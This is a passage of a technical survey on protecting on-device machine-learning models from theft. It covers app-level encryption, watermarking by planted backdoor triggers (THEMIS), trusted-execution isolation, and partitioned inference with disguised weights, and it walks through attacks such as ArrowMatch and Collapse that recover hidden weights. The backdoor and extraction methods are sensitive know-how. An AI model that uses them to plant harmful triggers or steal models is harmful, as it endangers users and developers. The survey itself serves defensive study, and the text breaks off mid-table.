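MMGuard also checks the model file's hash when the app starts the model, and stops if it differs from the stored value. This catches an attacker who replaces only the model file, for example with a backdoored version. MMGuard uses MD5, an obsolete hash function for which people can construct two files with the same hash. Making a file that matches an existing file's hash is still impractical, but a new design should use a modern hash function.

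These changes added an average of about 449 ms to start-up across five models, from 112 ms for MobileNet to 952 ms for the much larger ResNet50. Each later inference took at most 16 ms longer. The tool automatically protected 37 of 58 real apps. The others used file formats, layer types or operations that the prototype could not handle.

Some related schemes alter far fewer weights. *Intellectual Property Protection for Deep Learning Model and Dataset Intelligence* (2024) describes NNSplitter, which changes a small fraction of the weights and keeps their positions and original values as the secret. This makes the model quick to restore, but the developer still needs somewhere safe to store the secret, such as a TEE.

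MMGuard's check is part of the app's inference library, so an attacker who controls the app can replace the library with one that skips the comparison or always accepts the result. The attacker can also leave the check in place and copy the key or the restored weights while the app runs. Hua and colleagues suggest keeping the secret in a TEE or on a server, but their design still combines the key with the weights in the ordinary inference library. By default, the tool uses the app's signature as the secret, which every copy of the app carries.

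MMGuard protects a released app by unpacking it, replacing its library and model, and repacking it, without the source code. An attacker can use the same procedure to remove the protection. Repackaging invalidates the developer's signature, but that hardly matters to a thief who runs the altered app on his own phone. Hua and colleagues demonstrate their tool against a thief who moves the model to another app and an attacker who swaps the model file, but not against anyone who also edits the library.

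### Marking a model to prove theft later

A watermark is a hidden feature that lets an owner recognise a stolen model. Some methods hide it in the weights, but the owner must then read the suspect model to find it, which a thief can prevent by encrypting the model. In other methods, the owner plants a backdoor by training the model to give a secret response, such as a particular wrong label whenever an image contains a small square. The owner can check for that response by using the suspect app normally.

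Huang, Zhang and colleagues designed THEMIS so that an app store could add such a mark to a finished app. TFLite model files can be edited, although developers describe them as read-only because the standard software has no function for editing them. Google publishes the format's schema, which specifies every field. THEMIS uses the schema to generate code that reads each field into an editable object, then adds code that writes the objects back in the same format.

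The tool next calculates new weights for a layer near the model's output. It runs images with the trigger through the model and records the layer's inputs *T* and its scores for each label. It swaps the score of the correct label with that of the chosen wrong label, which gives a new set of scores *S*′. It then solves for weights that produce those scores:

*W*′ = *T*⁺(*S*′ − *b*)

Here *b* is the layer's constant offset, and *T*⁺ is the pseudoinverse of *T*, which acts as an inverse for matrices that do not have one. The calculation needs only one pass through the model and no training.

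An app store usually lacks the developer's training data. If the app has a file listing the model's labels, the store can search for matching images. If it does not, THEMIS takes pictures from a large public collection, lets the model label them, and builds substitute examples from the patterns they share. Huang and colleagues compared these situations using three types of model and four image datasets:

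| Data available for marking | Trigger images that produced the secret label | Largest loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty of suitable data | 93–99% | 0.9 points |
| A tenth as much | 87–95% | 6.7 points |
| No suitable data, labels missing | 80–90% | 12.8 points |

A traffic-sign model lost the most accuracy, falling from 88.06 to 75.30 percent. Few developers would accept that loss for evidence they may never need, so a store would do better to ask the developer for sample data or let the developer add the watermark.

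THEMIS marked models in 327 of the 403 real apps, or 81 percent. An app counted as a success if it kept running and gave the secret response, so the figure does not measure how much accuracy the apps lost. Some attempts failed because THEMIS could not extract an encrypted model, and others because the app resisted repackaging. A developer's own defences can therefore prevent a store from adding a mark.

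A trigger can also endanger honest users if someone discovers it. In the tests on real apps, triggers made a skin-cancer app replace "melanoma" with another diagnosis and a traffic app misread a stop sign. Owners could reduce this danger by choosing a trigger and a wrong label that can't be used to cause harm.

The store tests a suspect model by submitting trigger images, and claims a match if at least 40 percent produce the secret label. The researchers chose this threshold after comparing 100 marked models with 100 unmarked ones. They report that the mark survived three methods of training an imitation. They did not test whether a thief could erase it by fine-tuning the model or deleting some weights, because they consider phone models read-only and untrainable. That reasoning is weak, because THEMIS makes these models writable and REOM, the conversion system described earlier, restored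 the gradients needed for training. The researchers also assume that only authorised app stores will have THEMIS, but they published its source code.

Converting a stolen model to another format should not remove a secret response if the conversion preserves the model's answers. In one test, Huang and colleagues converted a PyTorch model to TFLite, watermarked it and converted it back, and the watermark still worked. Conversion can destroy a watermark that exists only in the file's metadata, and coarser quantisation might weaken a secret response. A thief can also wrap the model in new code that crops or blurs every image first, which may stop the trigger from working. These attacks are plausible, but the THEMIS experiments do not measure them.

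Even a watermark that survives may not settle who owns the model. A thief can add a second watermark and claim ownership, so the real owner needs a dated record from someone both sides trust, such as the app store. The watermark also cannot identify which customer leaked the model if every customer received the same copy.

### Casual and skilled copiers

Encryption and ModelObfuscator stop a casual copier, who only looks for readable model files in app packages. With MMGuard, he can still copy the model, but the copy gives poor answers. These measures cost little compared with training a model. Few models in the THEMIS sample were encrypted, so wider use of encryption would remove many easy targets.

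A skilled attacker may not need to extract or understand the model. A tool such as Ren and colleagues' DeMistify can make the app run the model for the attacker, using the app's own decryption, keys and library. *DEMISTIFY*, the paper on that tool, concludes that developers' existing protections are insufficient.

The skilled copier spends most of his effort building the tool, which can then attack many apps in minutes each. Unusual encryption and file formats help because they force him to adapt the tool to each app. This may be enough protection for a model that the developer replaces every few months. It is much less useful for a model that stays valuable for years, because a skilled copier has time to extract the weights and publish them for any casual copier to use.

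## Running the whole model in isolated hardware

Running the whole model in a trusted execution environment (TEE) prevents memory-capture tools from reading the decrypted weights. Other designs save time by isolating only part of the model, but the developer must then disguise the rest or leave it exposed. On phones, the TEE is usually the secure world of Arm's TrustZone or a protected virtual machine.

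### TrustZone and protected virtual machines

TrustZone is a hardware feature of Arm processors that divides a phone into a normal world and a secure world. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes two controllers that enforce this division. One marks up to eight unbroken blocks of memory as secure and stops the normal world from reading them. The other stops normal-world software from accessing devices that belong to the secure world. The secure world, however, can read all of the phone's memory.

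The secure world has its own small operating system, which runs programs called trusted applications. A developer who puts a model there must trust the hardware, that operating system and the secure monitor, which switches the processor between worlds. The developer must also trust the phone to verify all this software when it starts.

Android's protected Kernel-based Virtual Machine (pKVM) creates isolated virtual machines inside the normal world instead. Each behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system, and a program called a hypervisor keeps it apart from the rest of the phone. *ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) explains that pKVM's hypervisor gives every page, or small block of memory, exactly one owner: Android, a virtual machine or the hypervisor itself. When Android hands a page to a virtual machine, the hypervisor removes it from the address tables that the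 processor uses for Android, so Android can no longer read it. Android can always take the page back, but the hypervisor erases it first.

Cameras, accelerators and other devices can read memory without going through the processor. The hypervisor therefore also controls the IOMMU, which limits the memory pages each device can reach.

pKVM's hypervisor had about 12,000 lines of code before Moon and colleagues extended it. The Linux kernel, on which Android relies, has about 40 million, according to *FlexServe*, though any one phone uses only a fraction of them. The small hypervisor is easier to check, but a developer who relies on pKVM must still trust TrustZone, because privileged software in the secure world can read the hypervisor's memory and that of every virtual machine.

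Neither TrustZone nor pKVM is designed to stop someone who opens the phone and reads its memory chips. TrustZone does not require memory to be encrypted, and pKVM protects only against hostile software. This gap matters when the phone's owner is the thief, although the attack takes far more skill and equipment than copying a file.

### One protected inference

Bayerl, Frassetto and colleagues gave an early demonstration of whole-model isolation in *OFFLINE MODEL GUARD*. They ran a speech keyword recogniser in real time in a TEE on a HiKey 960, an Arm development board. They wanted to keep both the user's speech private and the provider's model secret, without a network connection. They rejected purely cryptographic methods because these were too slow and needed frequent contact with a server. However, a keyword recogniser is very small, and they ran it with a version of Google's TensorFlow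 Lite made for microcontrollers.

ASGARD, the system that Moon and colleagues built on pKVM, handles larger models and shows the full sequence:

1. Start-up. Each program in the boot chain verifies the next. The hypervisor takes control of the address tables and the accelerator's reset function before an attacker can interfere.
2. Creating the virtual machine. Android loads the virtual machine's software, but it starts only if the phone is genuine, its bootloader is locked and the model's provider has signed the software. The phone then gives the virtual machine two secrets: an attestation key, which proves its identity, and a sealing key, which encrypts data so that only this virtual machine can reopen it.
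3. Attestation. The virtual machine contacts the provider's server and proves with its attestation key that it is the approved software on a genuine phone. The two then set up an encrypted channel.
4. Release. The provider sends the model through that channel. A developer could instead ship an encrypted model with the app and send only the decryption key at this point. Before the virtual machine shuts down, it seals the model and saves it in ordinary storage, so later sessions do not need the server.
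5. Loading. The virtual machine decrypts the model in its private memory and asks the hypervisor for exclusive use of the accelerator.
6. Computation and output. The app places an input in shared memory. The virtual machine runs the model and returns only the final answer, such as a label, without the confidence scores that would help someone train an imitation.

The attestation step makes this much stronger than ordinary encryption, because the server releases the secret only to software that the attacker cannot read or alter. The locked-bootloader rule also denies the feature to honest owners who have unlocked their bootloaders. Sealing hides the stored model, but alone it does not stop Android from returning an older sealed copy.

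The app that requests the model's answer usually stays in the normal world. An attacker who controls Android can therefore read or change the user's input and the model's answer, even though the weights remain secret. The attacker can also keep using the model through the app.

*FlexServe* partly remedies this by having its isolated program sign a receipt containing the hashes of the request and the response. A remote server can then confirm that the answer came from that model and that input. A bank could use the receipt to detect an altered answer, but not to detect that the owner had fed the model a recorded face. The receipt is less useful to the app on the phone, since an attacker can change the app's code to skip the check. Input and output are both protected only if another trusted application makes the request.

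### Memory, speed and accelerators

The secure world is far too small for a language model. Moon and colleagues put its usual memory at 10 to 32 MB, which the phone sets aside at start-up. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model needs 7.5 GB at 8 bits per weight. Few phones could reserve that much permanently. *FlexServe* reports that a OnePlus 12 with 16 GB of memory was using 8.83 GB immediately after start-up.

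Borrowing memory only when the model runs is slow. TrustZone needs unbroken blocks of memory, so Android has to move other data out of the way. Allocating 8 GB this way on FlexServe's test board took 6.44 seconds, compared with 0.56 seconds for ordinary memory. Wang and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B took 11.6 seconds to start in a simple TrustZone design. Preparing the inference software took 2.3 seconds, clearing memory took up to 4.2 seconds, and decryption took 0.9 seconds. Most of the rest was spent reading the model file.

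Computation is also slow. *Confidential Deep Learning* (2019) described TEE operations as typically orders of magnitude slower than the same operations outside. For language models, much of the difference comes from losing the neural processing unit (NPU), which speeds up AI calculations. Wang and colleagues found that a processor without an NPU took 164 seconds to process a 512-token prompt. Their board's NPU made prompt processing 12.5 times faster, but text generation only 1.3 times faster.

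Phone makers leave the NPU in the normal world because the camera and other features use it. Moving it into the secure world means also moving its driver, the software that controls it. Wang and colleagues estimate that the driver for their Rockchip NPU, together with the code it depends on, is more than 60,000 lines long. Any flaw in that code could expose everything else in the secure world. Switching the NPU from one driver to another also takes 32 milliseconds each time.

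ASGARD avoids rewriting the driver by running a trimmed copy of Linux in the virtual machine, where the manufacturer's driver works unchanged. The hypervisor lets the NPU access only that virtual machine's memory, and resets the NPU before any other software uses it so that no weights remain. This added about 2,200 lines of code to the hypervisor. The developer must also trust the virtual machine's software, which takes up 17.4 MB.

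ASGARD's main delay comes from operations that the NPU cannot perform. At each one, the NPU interrupts the processor, and the phone must briefly leave the virtual machine to handle the interruption. Moon and colleagues reorder the model's operations so that the processor can handle several of these together. For one text-generating model, this cut the number of exits from 38 to 20 and the slowdown from 33.9 to 3.3 percent. One object-detection model ran slightly faster than its unprotected version, because the unprotected version had not been reordered.

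TZ-LLM, the system of Wang and colleagues, stays with TrustZone and hides the loading time by fetching and decrypting later layers while it computes earlier ones. This is possible because a language model uses its weights in a fixed order. The system extends the secure block as the weights arrive and shrinks it afterwards. If memory is plentiful, it keeps the earliest layers ready for the next request. It splits the NPU driver between about 1,000 lines in the secure world, which start the protected jobs, and the full driver outside, which handles scheduling and power.

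FlexServe combines TrustZone with a hypervisor-level monitor of about 4,500 lines of code. The monitor can hide any page from Android, so the system does not need an unbroken block of memory, and obtaining 8 GB takes 0.57 seconds. When other apps need memory, Android can request pages back, and the isolated program selects which to release. It releases pages of weights first because it can erase them and reload them later, while it must encrypt and save pages that hold a conversation's intermediate results. Switching the NPU between protected and ordinary use takes 0.21 milliseconds.

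| System | Test hardware | Models | Cost compared with unprotected inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASGARD | Rockchip RK3588S with Android 13 | Six small image and text models | From 1.4% faster to 6.1% slower |
| TZ-LLM | Orange Pi board with Rockchip 3588 | Several language models, including Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3-8B | First token 5.2–28.3% later; decoding (writing the answer) 1.3–4.9% slower |
| FlexServe | NanoPC-T6 board with 16 GB of memory | Language models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters | Decoding 0.57–6.29% slower |

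How small these overheads look depends on the baseline and the size of the model tested. Wang and colleagues' unprotected version also loaded its weights in stages, so their figures measure the overhead of isolation, not how much longer a user would wait than with an app whose model is already in memory. FlexServe's best-known result is a first token 10 times sooner on average than with a basic TrustZone design, which FlexServe's own developers built. Against an improved design with the NPU and staged loading, the gain was 2.4 times. Moon and colleagues tested ASGARD with models that needed at most about 55 MB, in a virtual machine with 512 MB, so their results don't show how it would handle a language model of several gigabytes.

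None of the three teams reports running its system on a retail phone. Both language-model systems come from the same institute at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, so independent tests would be useful.

The designers of the two systems also disagree about page-by-page protection. Wang and colleagues rejected it because the extra address tables slow down ordinary apps for as long as they are active, by 2.0 percent on average and at most 9.8 percent in their measurements. In FlexServe's tests, the average slowdown was similar, at 2.46 percent, and ordinary apps kept 97.2 percent of their normal performance when memory management was included. FlexServe switches the tables off when nobody is using the model, but Wang and colleagues object that the phone must then erase the protected memory, which slows the next request. Page-by-page protection therefore seems better suited to occasional use of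 a large model than to an assistant that runs all day.

### Attacks on the boundary

A TEE keeps a model secret only if its own software is sound. Moon and colleagues cite a 2020 survey by Cerdeira and colleagues of security flaws in TrustZone systems. An attacker who exploits a flaw in a trusted application gains some access to the secure world. If the attacker then takes over the secure world's operating system, they can read everything on the phone, including pKVM's virtual machines.

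Arm's planned Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) would reduce this danger by isolating protected areas from the secure world as well, and it would encrypt their memory. Moon and colleagues reported in early 2025 that no hardware with CCA was available.

Attestation depends on the boot chain, so a flaw there can undermine every later step. The New Indian Express reported in May 2026 that Kaspersky, a security company, had found a flaw in the start-up code of several Qualcomm Snapdragon chipsets, some of them used in phones. In some cases the flaw could give an attacker full control of the device. Such an attacker might be able to run altered software that still appeared genuine to a provider's server.

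Malicious apps can also exploit accelerators. In *Speed Kills*, Danduri and Machiry (2026) tested seven accelerators, from Google, NVIDIA, Hailo, Texas Instruments, NXP, AWS and Rockchip, and found that a malicious app could make six of them perform operations that the app had no permission to perform. This is a confused deputy attack, in which a privileged component acts for someone who lacks the privilege.

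Danduri's talk *Speed Kills* traces the problem to how accelerators handle memory. The main processor keeps separate address tables for each app, which determine the memory that app may use. The NPU he examined had one set of tables for all apps and did not track which app had sent a command. An app could therefore send a command that referred to memory it was not allowed to use, and the NPU would carry it out. Manufacturers chose this design because checking each command slows inference.

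Danduri and Machiry say the flaw affects more than 128 chip designs and over 100 million devices. They propose having the system check the accelerator's memory requests when needed, which added about 15 percent overhead in a simulation. The seven companies do not include Apple, Qualcomm, Samsung or MediaTek, so the study does not show how many phones are vulnerable, although The New Indian Express presented the finding as a risk to smartphones, among other devices.

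The attack is most worrying for models that apps decrypt in ordinary memory, because a malicious app might reach them without first gaining root. Isolating the whole model should contain the attack if the designers have correctly restricted which memory the accelerator can reach. In ASGARD, for example, while Android is using the NPU, the NPU can reach only Android's pages, so a malicious command should not expose the virtual machine. Isolation systems that share an accelerator rely heavily on these limits and on a complete reset at each change of user.

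An attacker outside the boundary can also learn parts of the model's architecture from the timing of ASGARD's NPU interrupts, because these go to Android first. Moon and colleagues consider a more serious possibility, in which the attacker sends false interrupts to make the model continue from incomplete results. With carefully chosen intermediate values, an operation might then output its raw weights. They think extracting a whole model this way would be difficult, and suggest that the hypervisor check that interrupts are genuine.

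All three systems leave side-channel attacks out of scope. Moon and colleagues argue that most such attacks reveal a model's architecture or help to train an imitation, and that recovering the weights tends to require physical access. Their argument may understate the risk on future hardware. *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (2025) cites an attack called HyperTheft that takes weights from TEE-protected networks through ciphertext side channels, which are patterns in encrypted memory. Encrypting memory makes it harder to read directly but does not necessarily hide these patterns.

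### Why few apps use whole-model isolation

Isolating the whole model takes much more cooperation from phone makers than using the model encryption that Apple and Samsung already offer third-party developers. A phone starts FlexServe's isolated program only if the device's manufacturer has signed it, so an app developer could not add it alone. ASGARD needs changes to the hypervisor, and TZ-LLM needs changes to the secure world and the NPU driver.

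Android's protected virtual machines come closer to a general service, but the version that Moon and colleagues started from assigned every hardware device to Android, so a model in such a virtual machine could use only the main processor. That may be enough for a keyword recogniser or a small classifier, but a language model would be slow to start answering.

Moon and colleagues blame the lack of adoption mainly on TrustZone's fixed division of resources and on incompatible software. Chip makers often keep their NPU software closed, and it does not run on the secure world's specialised operating systems. FlexServe's developers had to use software from a community project that had reverse-engineered their board's NPU, because the official software did not support their changes.

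Each chip also needs separate work. Moon and colleagues examined Google's Pixel 6 and concluded that ASGARD would need a new version of the phone's IOMMU driver. It would also have to reset the accelerator through the secure world, which could add delay. A developer whose app runs on hundreds of different phones would need a fallback for those without support. Unless that fallback ran on a server, an attacker could extract the AI model from one of the unsupported phones.

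Developers who don't even encrypt their model files are unlikely to take on this work for a feature that users can't see. The first wide use may instead come from phone makers protecting their own models, since they already control the signing keys, the hypervisor and the drivers.

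## Splitting a model between isolated memory and the accelerator

Partitioned inference runs part of a model in the TEE and the rest on an accelerator in the normal world. The developer still needs some code in the TEE, but the phone maker does not have to move the accelerator or its driver there. However, an attacker who controls the phone can read everything the accelerator handles, including the weights it uses.

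The usual division follows the structure of the network. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it for transformers, the design behind most language models. The linear layers hold the proprietary weights and need heavy computation because each one multiplies its input by a large matrix. The steps between them, such as activation functions (simple formulas applied to each number separately), need little computation. Some designers keep a few complete layers in the TEE, while others keep only the light steps there and disguise the weights before sending the matrix multiplications outside.

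How much time partitioning saves depends on which hardware the TEE can use. *LoRO* (Xiong et al., 2025) reports an average latency 1.49 times that of unprotected inference for its partitioned design, compared with 112 times for running everything in the TEE. Partitioning saves much less time where the TEE can use the NPU, as in TZ-LLM and FlexServe.

### Leaving whole layers outside

DarkneTZ (Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2020) splits a network by layer. According to *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), it runs the layers nearest the output in the trusted execution environment (TEE) and leaves the others unprotected. Serdab protects the layers nearest the input instead, and AegisDNN protects some in the middle. These designs enter the TEE only a fixed number of times per inference, but an attacker can copy every layer left outside.

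Hiding the remaining layers protects a model less if the developer started from a public one. Fine-tuned weights are often close to the public ones, so the public version of a hidden layer is a good substitute for the private one. An attacker can combine the exposed private layers with public versions of the hidden ones, then train the result briefly on answers from the app. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2024) examined the security of partitioned designs. According to Mao and colleagues, its attack can use the similarity between public and private weights to help recover a model.

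TEESlice, the alternative from the same researchers, puts only public layers outside the TEE and keeps the private knowledge in small slices that run inside it. An attacker who copies the exposed weights therefore gets only what was already public. TEESlice also encrypts the intermediate results it sends to the public layers, since these could help someone reconstruct the slices.

The developer has to train the model in this divided form, which can change its accuracy. In Mao and colleagues' tests on small images, TEESlice raised the accuracy of the AlexNet network from 82.18 to 84.72 percent on a ten-category task, but lowered that of ResNet-18 from 74.68 to 71.53 percent on a 100-category task. The TEE and the accelerator must also exchange data repeatedly as the model runs, which slows inference.

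TensorShield (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) divides a model more finely, shielding the tensors (arrays of numbers) that its designers consider critical. Like DarkneTZ, it depends on choosing the right parts to hide.

### Disguising the weights

Suppose a layer has a weight matrix *W* and receives an input *X*, so its correct output is *XW*. Obfuscated offloading gets this output in three steps:

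1. The TEE disguises the weights with a secret transformation *O* and releases *W̃* = *O*(*W*).
2. The accelerator multiplies the input by the disguised weights and returns *XW̃*.
3. The TEE applies a matching recovery operation, Rec, which gives Rec(*XW̃*) = *XW*.

Zhou and colleagues set three conditions for such a scheme. Correctness requires the equation in step 3 to hold for every input and every weight matrix. The cost condition is

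*C*(*O*) + *C*(Rec) ≪ *C*(*XW*)

which means that disguising the weights and recovering the output must take far less work than the multiplication itself. The scheme must also stop an attacker from using the exposed data to build a copy nearly as accurate as the original. In their tests, "nearly" means within five percentage points.

A dense random mask meets the correctness and secrecy conditions but does not reduce the TEE's computation. The TEE adds a random number to every weight and releases *W̃* = *W* + *R*. To recover the output, it must calculate *XW̃* − *XR*, and *XR* is as large a multiplication as *XW*. It cannot calculate *XR* in advance because *X* depends on the user's input.

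Efficient schemes therefore use simpler disguises. Zhou and colleagues found that every weight transformation in seven published schemes consists of one or more of four operations. The last column of the table below shows the results of applying their formulas to a 768 × 768 matrix, the size of some layers in the language model BERT-Base.

| Operation | Released weights | Example | How the TEE recovers *XW* | Multiplications or divisions in the TEE, per row of *X* |
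|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | *W*Π: the columns in a secret order | TransLinkGuard | Puts the outputs back in order | 0 |
| Scaling | *WD*: each column multiplied by a secret number | Soter, TSQP | Divides each output by that number | 768 |
| Sparse mask | *W* + *S*: a few weights changed | NNSplitter | Subtracts *XS* | About 5,900 if *S* changes 1% of the weights |
| Low-rank mask | *W* + *AB*ᵀ: every weight changed, in a simple pattern | LoRO | Subtracts (*XA*)*B*ᵀ | 3,072 at rank 2 |
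| Dense random mask | *W* + *R*: every weight changed at random | None of the seven | Subtracts *XR* | 589,824 |

A low-rank mask is the product *AB*ᵀ of two narrow matrices, *A* and *B*, which have only two columns each at rank 2. The product is a full-size matrix, but each of its columns is a weighted sum of the same two columns of *A*. The TEE saves work by multiplying *X* by *A* first, which leaves only two numbers per row to multiply by *B*ᵀ.

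The schemes are slower than these counts imply. In Zhou and colleagues' prototype, the graphics processor needed about 0.25 milliseconds to multiply a 768-row input by such a matrix. Undoing the disguise in the TEE took 0.87 milliseconds for scaling, 4.12 for permutation, 5.93 for a rank-2 mask and 7.43 for a sparse mask. Permutation requires no arithmetic but takes time because the data must be moved.

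A full block of BERT-Base took 923 milliseconds to run under ArrowCloak, a scheme that combines three of the operations. The graphics processor accounted for about 6 milliseconds of that time, transfers for 390 and recovery for 461. The prototype runs Python code in an Intel TEE and exchanges data through sockets, a general-purpose way for programs to communicate, so a carefully written phone version could be much faster.

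The TEE must also keep the accelerator from learning a layer's true inputs and outputs together. If an attacker can supply the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) to a layer with a two-by-two matrix and see the correct outputs, those outputs are the two rows of *W*. Recovering a larger matrix takes more inputs, but still only ordinary algebra. Mao and colleagues point out that an attacker who can't see the output directly can often infer it from the result of the next activation function.

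Some designs therefore also disguise the input. The TEE sends *X* + *M*, where *M* is a random mask, and subtracts *MW* from the accelerator's result. Unlike *XR*, *MW* does not depend on the user's input, so the TEE can calculate it beforehand. Each mask must be new and unpredictable. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes attacks on designs that save computation by building their masks from a fixed secret set of components.

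### Matching disguised columns to a public model

A small example shows why permutation and scaling are weak. Let *W* have the columns (3, 4) and (2, −1). The TEE multiplies the first by 0.5 and the second by 3, then swaps them, so the accelerator receives the columns (6, −3) and (1.5, 2). For the input (1, 1), the accelerator returns (3, 3.5). The TEE swaps these numbers and divides them by 0.5 and 3, which gives the correct output, (7, 1).

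The attacker does not know the order or the scale, but he has the public model from which the developer started. One of its columns is (3.1, 3.9). He compares it with each exposed column using cosine similarity, which measures whether two columns point in the same direction:

cos(*a*, *b*) = *a*·*b* / (|*a*| |*b*|)

Here *a*·*b* is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |*a*| is the length of *a*. The result is 1 when *a* and *b* point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Multiplying a column by a positive number does not change the result.

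- For (1.5, 2), the similarity is 12.45 / (2.5 × 4.982) = 0.9996.
- For (6, −3), it is 6.9 / (6.708 × 4.982) = 0.21.

The attacker concludes that (1.5, 2) disguises the column that was originally (3.1, 3.9). He then scales it to the length of the public column and gets about (2.99, 3.99), which is closer to the private column, (3, 4), than the public one was. Matching is even easier in real layers, because two random columns with 768 entries typically have a similarity of only about 0.04, so the right match stands out.

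*Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) presents ArrowMatch, an attack based on this principle. The attacker matches the columns of a permuted and scaled model, then fine-tunes the result on a small set of examples to correct the remaining errors. The attacker needs to know the public model, but Zhou and colleagues note that attackers can identify it with standard fingerprinting techniques.

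The same researchers proposed ArrowCloak as a countermeasure. Before shuffling the columns, it adds a different multiple of one secret vector, *v*, to each of them:

*W̃* = (*WD*₁ + *v***1**ᵀ*D*₂)Π

*D*₁ and *D*₂ hold the secret multipliers, **1**ᵀ is a row of ones that copies *v* into every column, and Π shuffles the result. Adding *v* changes each column's direction. In the example, adding (5, −5) to (1.5, 2) gives (6.5, −3), whose similarity to the public column is only 0.24.

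Wang and colleagues measured a total overhead on an Intel device 2.83 times lower than that of shielding the whole model. Mao and colleagues reported that ArrowCloak's latency was about 1.5 times that of TSQP, which only scales the columns.

### Removing the masks

ArrowCloak's mask has a weakness because it adds a multiple of the same vector to every column. In the example, adding any multiple of (5, −5) to a column leaves the sum of its entries unchanged, at 3.5 for both (1.5, 2) and (6.5, −3). An attacker who learns the mask's direction can therefore compare the parts of the columns that the mask doesn't affect. That is only one number in a two-entry column, but with 768 entries and a rank-2 mask it is 766 independent numbers, which is plenty for matching.

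In August 2026, *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* presented an attack on ArrowCloak through this low-rank structure. A month later, Zhou and colleagues published Collapse, which attacks all four operations together. They proved that any efficient combination of the four can take the form

*W̃* = (*W* + *S* + *L*)*D*Π

where *L* is the low-rank mask. An attack on this general form therefore covers every scheme in the family. Collapse uses several disguised versions of the same weights, which the attacker collects as the TEE changes its secret values:

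1. It aligns the columns. The attacker takes a group of columns from each of two versions and calculates their combined rank, the number of independent directions among them. If both groups hide the same 32 original columns under rank-2 masks, the rank is 36: 32 from the weights and two from each mask. Each original column that the groups do not share adds one. By exchanging columns and repeating the test, the attacker finds out which ones correspond.
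2. It removes the low-rank masks. In a pair of aligned versions, different blocks of columns have different weights but masks with the same directions. The attacker finds the directions that the blocks have in common, then uses a second pair of versions to solve for the mask in each column and subtract it.
3. It compares the remaining columns with the public model, as in ArrowMatch, to recover their order and approximate scale. Individual weights that differ unusually from the public ones probably belong to the sparse mask, so the attacker replaces them with public values. He then fine-tunes the model.

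The researchers tested Collapse on BERT-Base, the image model ViT-Base, and the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of the language model Qwen2.5. The attacker obtains labelled examples by querying the protected model, and the researchers limited these to at most 1 percent of the size of the original training set, or between about 670 and 3,930 examples for the three text tasks. The accuracies below are averages over ten combinations of model and task.

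| Attacker's starting point | Average accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| ArrowCloak's disguised weights, used directly | 40.97% |
| The public model alone | 62.51% |
| Weights recovered from TSQP | 90.53% |
| Weights recovered from LoRO | 90.63% |
| Weights recovered from ArrowCloak | 90.33% |
| Weights recovered from all four operations combined | 89.97% |
| The private weights without any disguise | 91.11% |

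An attacker using Collapse therefore does almost as well as one who finds the weights unprotected. The result for LoRO contradicts Xiong and colleagues' claim that the scheme limited stolen copies to 0.94 times the accuracy of a reference attack. Zhou and colleagues measured copies of LoRO-protected models at 1.45 times the accuracy of their own reference, which uses only the public model. The two papers may define the reference differently, but LoRO failed either way, because the copies came within half a percentage point of the unprotected result.

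The gap between 62.51 and 90 percent probably overstates the advantage of stealing weights. When fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative, the public version of Qwen2.5-0.5B reached only 51 percent accuracy, about the same as random guessing. A competent attacker could probably train it better with several hundred examples. The main accuracy tests also used a single run for each setting.

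Stronger evidence comes from a separate test on BERT-Base that compared the recovered masks with the real ones over three runs. Collapse aligned every column correctly and recovered the low-rank mask with 99.97 percent similarity. All these tests involved classification, so they do not show how well a stolen language model would generate text.

Frequently changing the secret values makes Collapse easier. Frequent key changes usually limit what an attacker can learn from each key, but here the weights stay the same under every key, so each change gives the attacker another view of them. The low-rank attack needs four aligned views. Keeping the same secret values permanently would deny the attacker the extra views, but it would not protect schemes that only permute or scale the weights, because matching needs only one view.

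Zhou and colleagues also propose an extended scheme that mixes both columns and rows in pairs, so an exposed column no longer corresponds to a single original column. In their prototype, the extended scheme took 903 milliseconds per block, slightly less than ArrowCloak. Collapse produced copies with an average accuracy of 62.23 percent, close to the result from the public model alone.

They tested the extended scheme only against the existing version of Collapse, which they had not adapted to it, and they claim no formal guarantee. Results also differed between models, which the average does not show. On the film-review task, the attack on Qwen2.5-0.5B reached 66.94 percent, well above the public model's 51.17 percent. Other results were far below the public model's, but in those cases an attacker would discard the disguised weights and use the public ones.

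An attacker could adapt the attack to columns by testing every pair of public columns against each exposed one, since a layer with 768 columns has only 294,528 possible pairs. Mixing the rows makes this harder because it also changes the order and content of the entries within each column. Whether it makes the search impractical is an open question.

### Amulet and MirageNet

Amulet and MirageNet use other disguises, and neither paper's authors tested them against Collapse.

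Amulet can use dense masks because it does not remove them after every layer. The TEE releases the weights of layer *i* as *Q*ᵢ₋₁⁻¹*W*ᵢ*Q*ᵢ, where each *Q* is a secret random matrix, and disguises the input as *PXQ*ᵢ₋₁. The accelerator multiplies the two:

(*PXQ*ᵢ₋₁)(*Q*ᵢ₋₁⁻¹*W*ᵢ*Q*ᵢ) = *PXW*ᵢ*Q*ᵢ

The inner masks cancel, and the output already has the mask that the next layer requires, so each multiplication is no larger than in the unprotected model. The TEE masks the weights once and is then needed only at the start and end of each inference.

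Activation functions complicate this, because applying one to a disguised matrix does not give a disguised version of the right answer. Amulet temporarily replaces the dense masks with shuffling and scaling inside a larger matrix, because ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, still works when numbers are reordered or multiplied by a positive factor. Each such step requires four extra matrix multiplications, all on the accelerator.

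*MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) protects only convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images. Its scheme, ConvShatter, subtracts a secret combination of random filters from each of a layer's filters. It then adds decoys to the altered and random filters, shuffles them and releases the full set. The accelerator applies all of these filters to the image, and the TEE combines the right outputs after each layer.

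| | Amulet | ConvShatter |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Image networks, BERT and GPT-2 | AlexNet, VGG16 and two ResNets |
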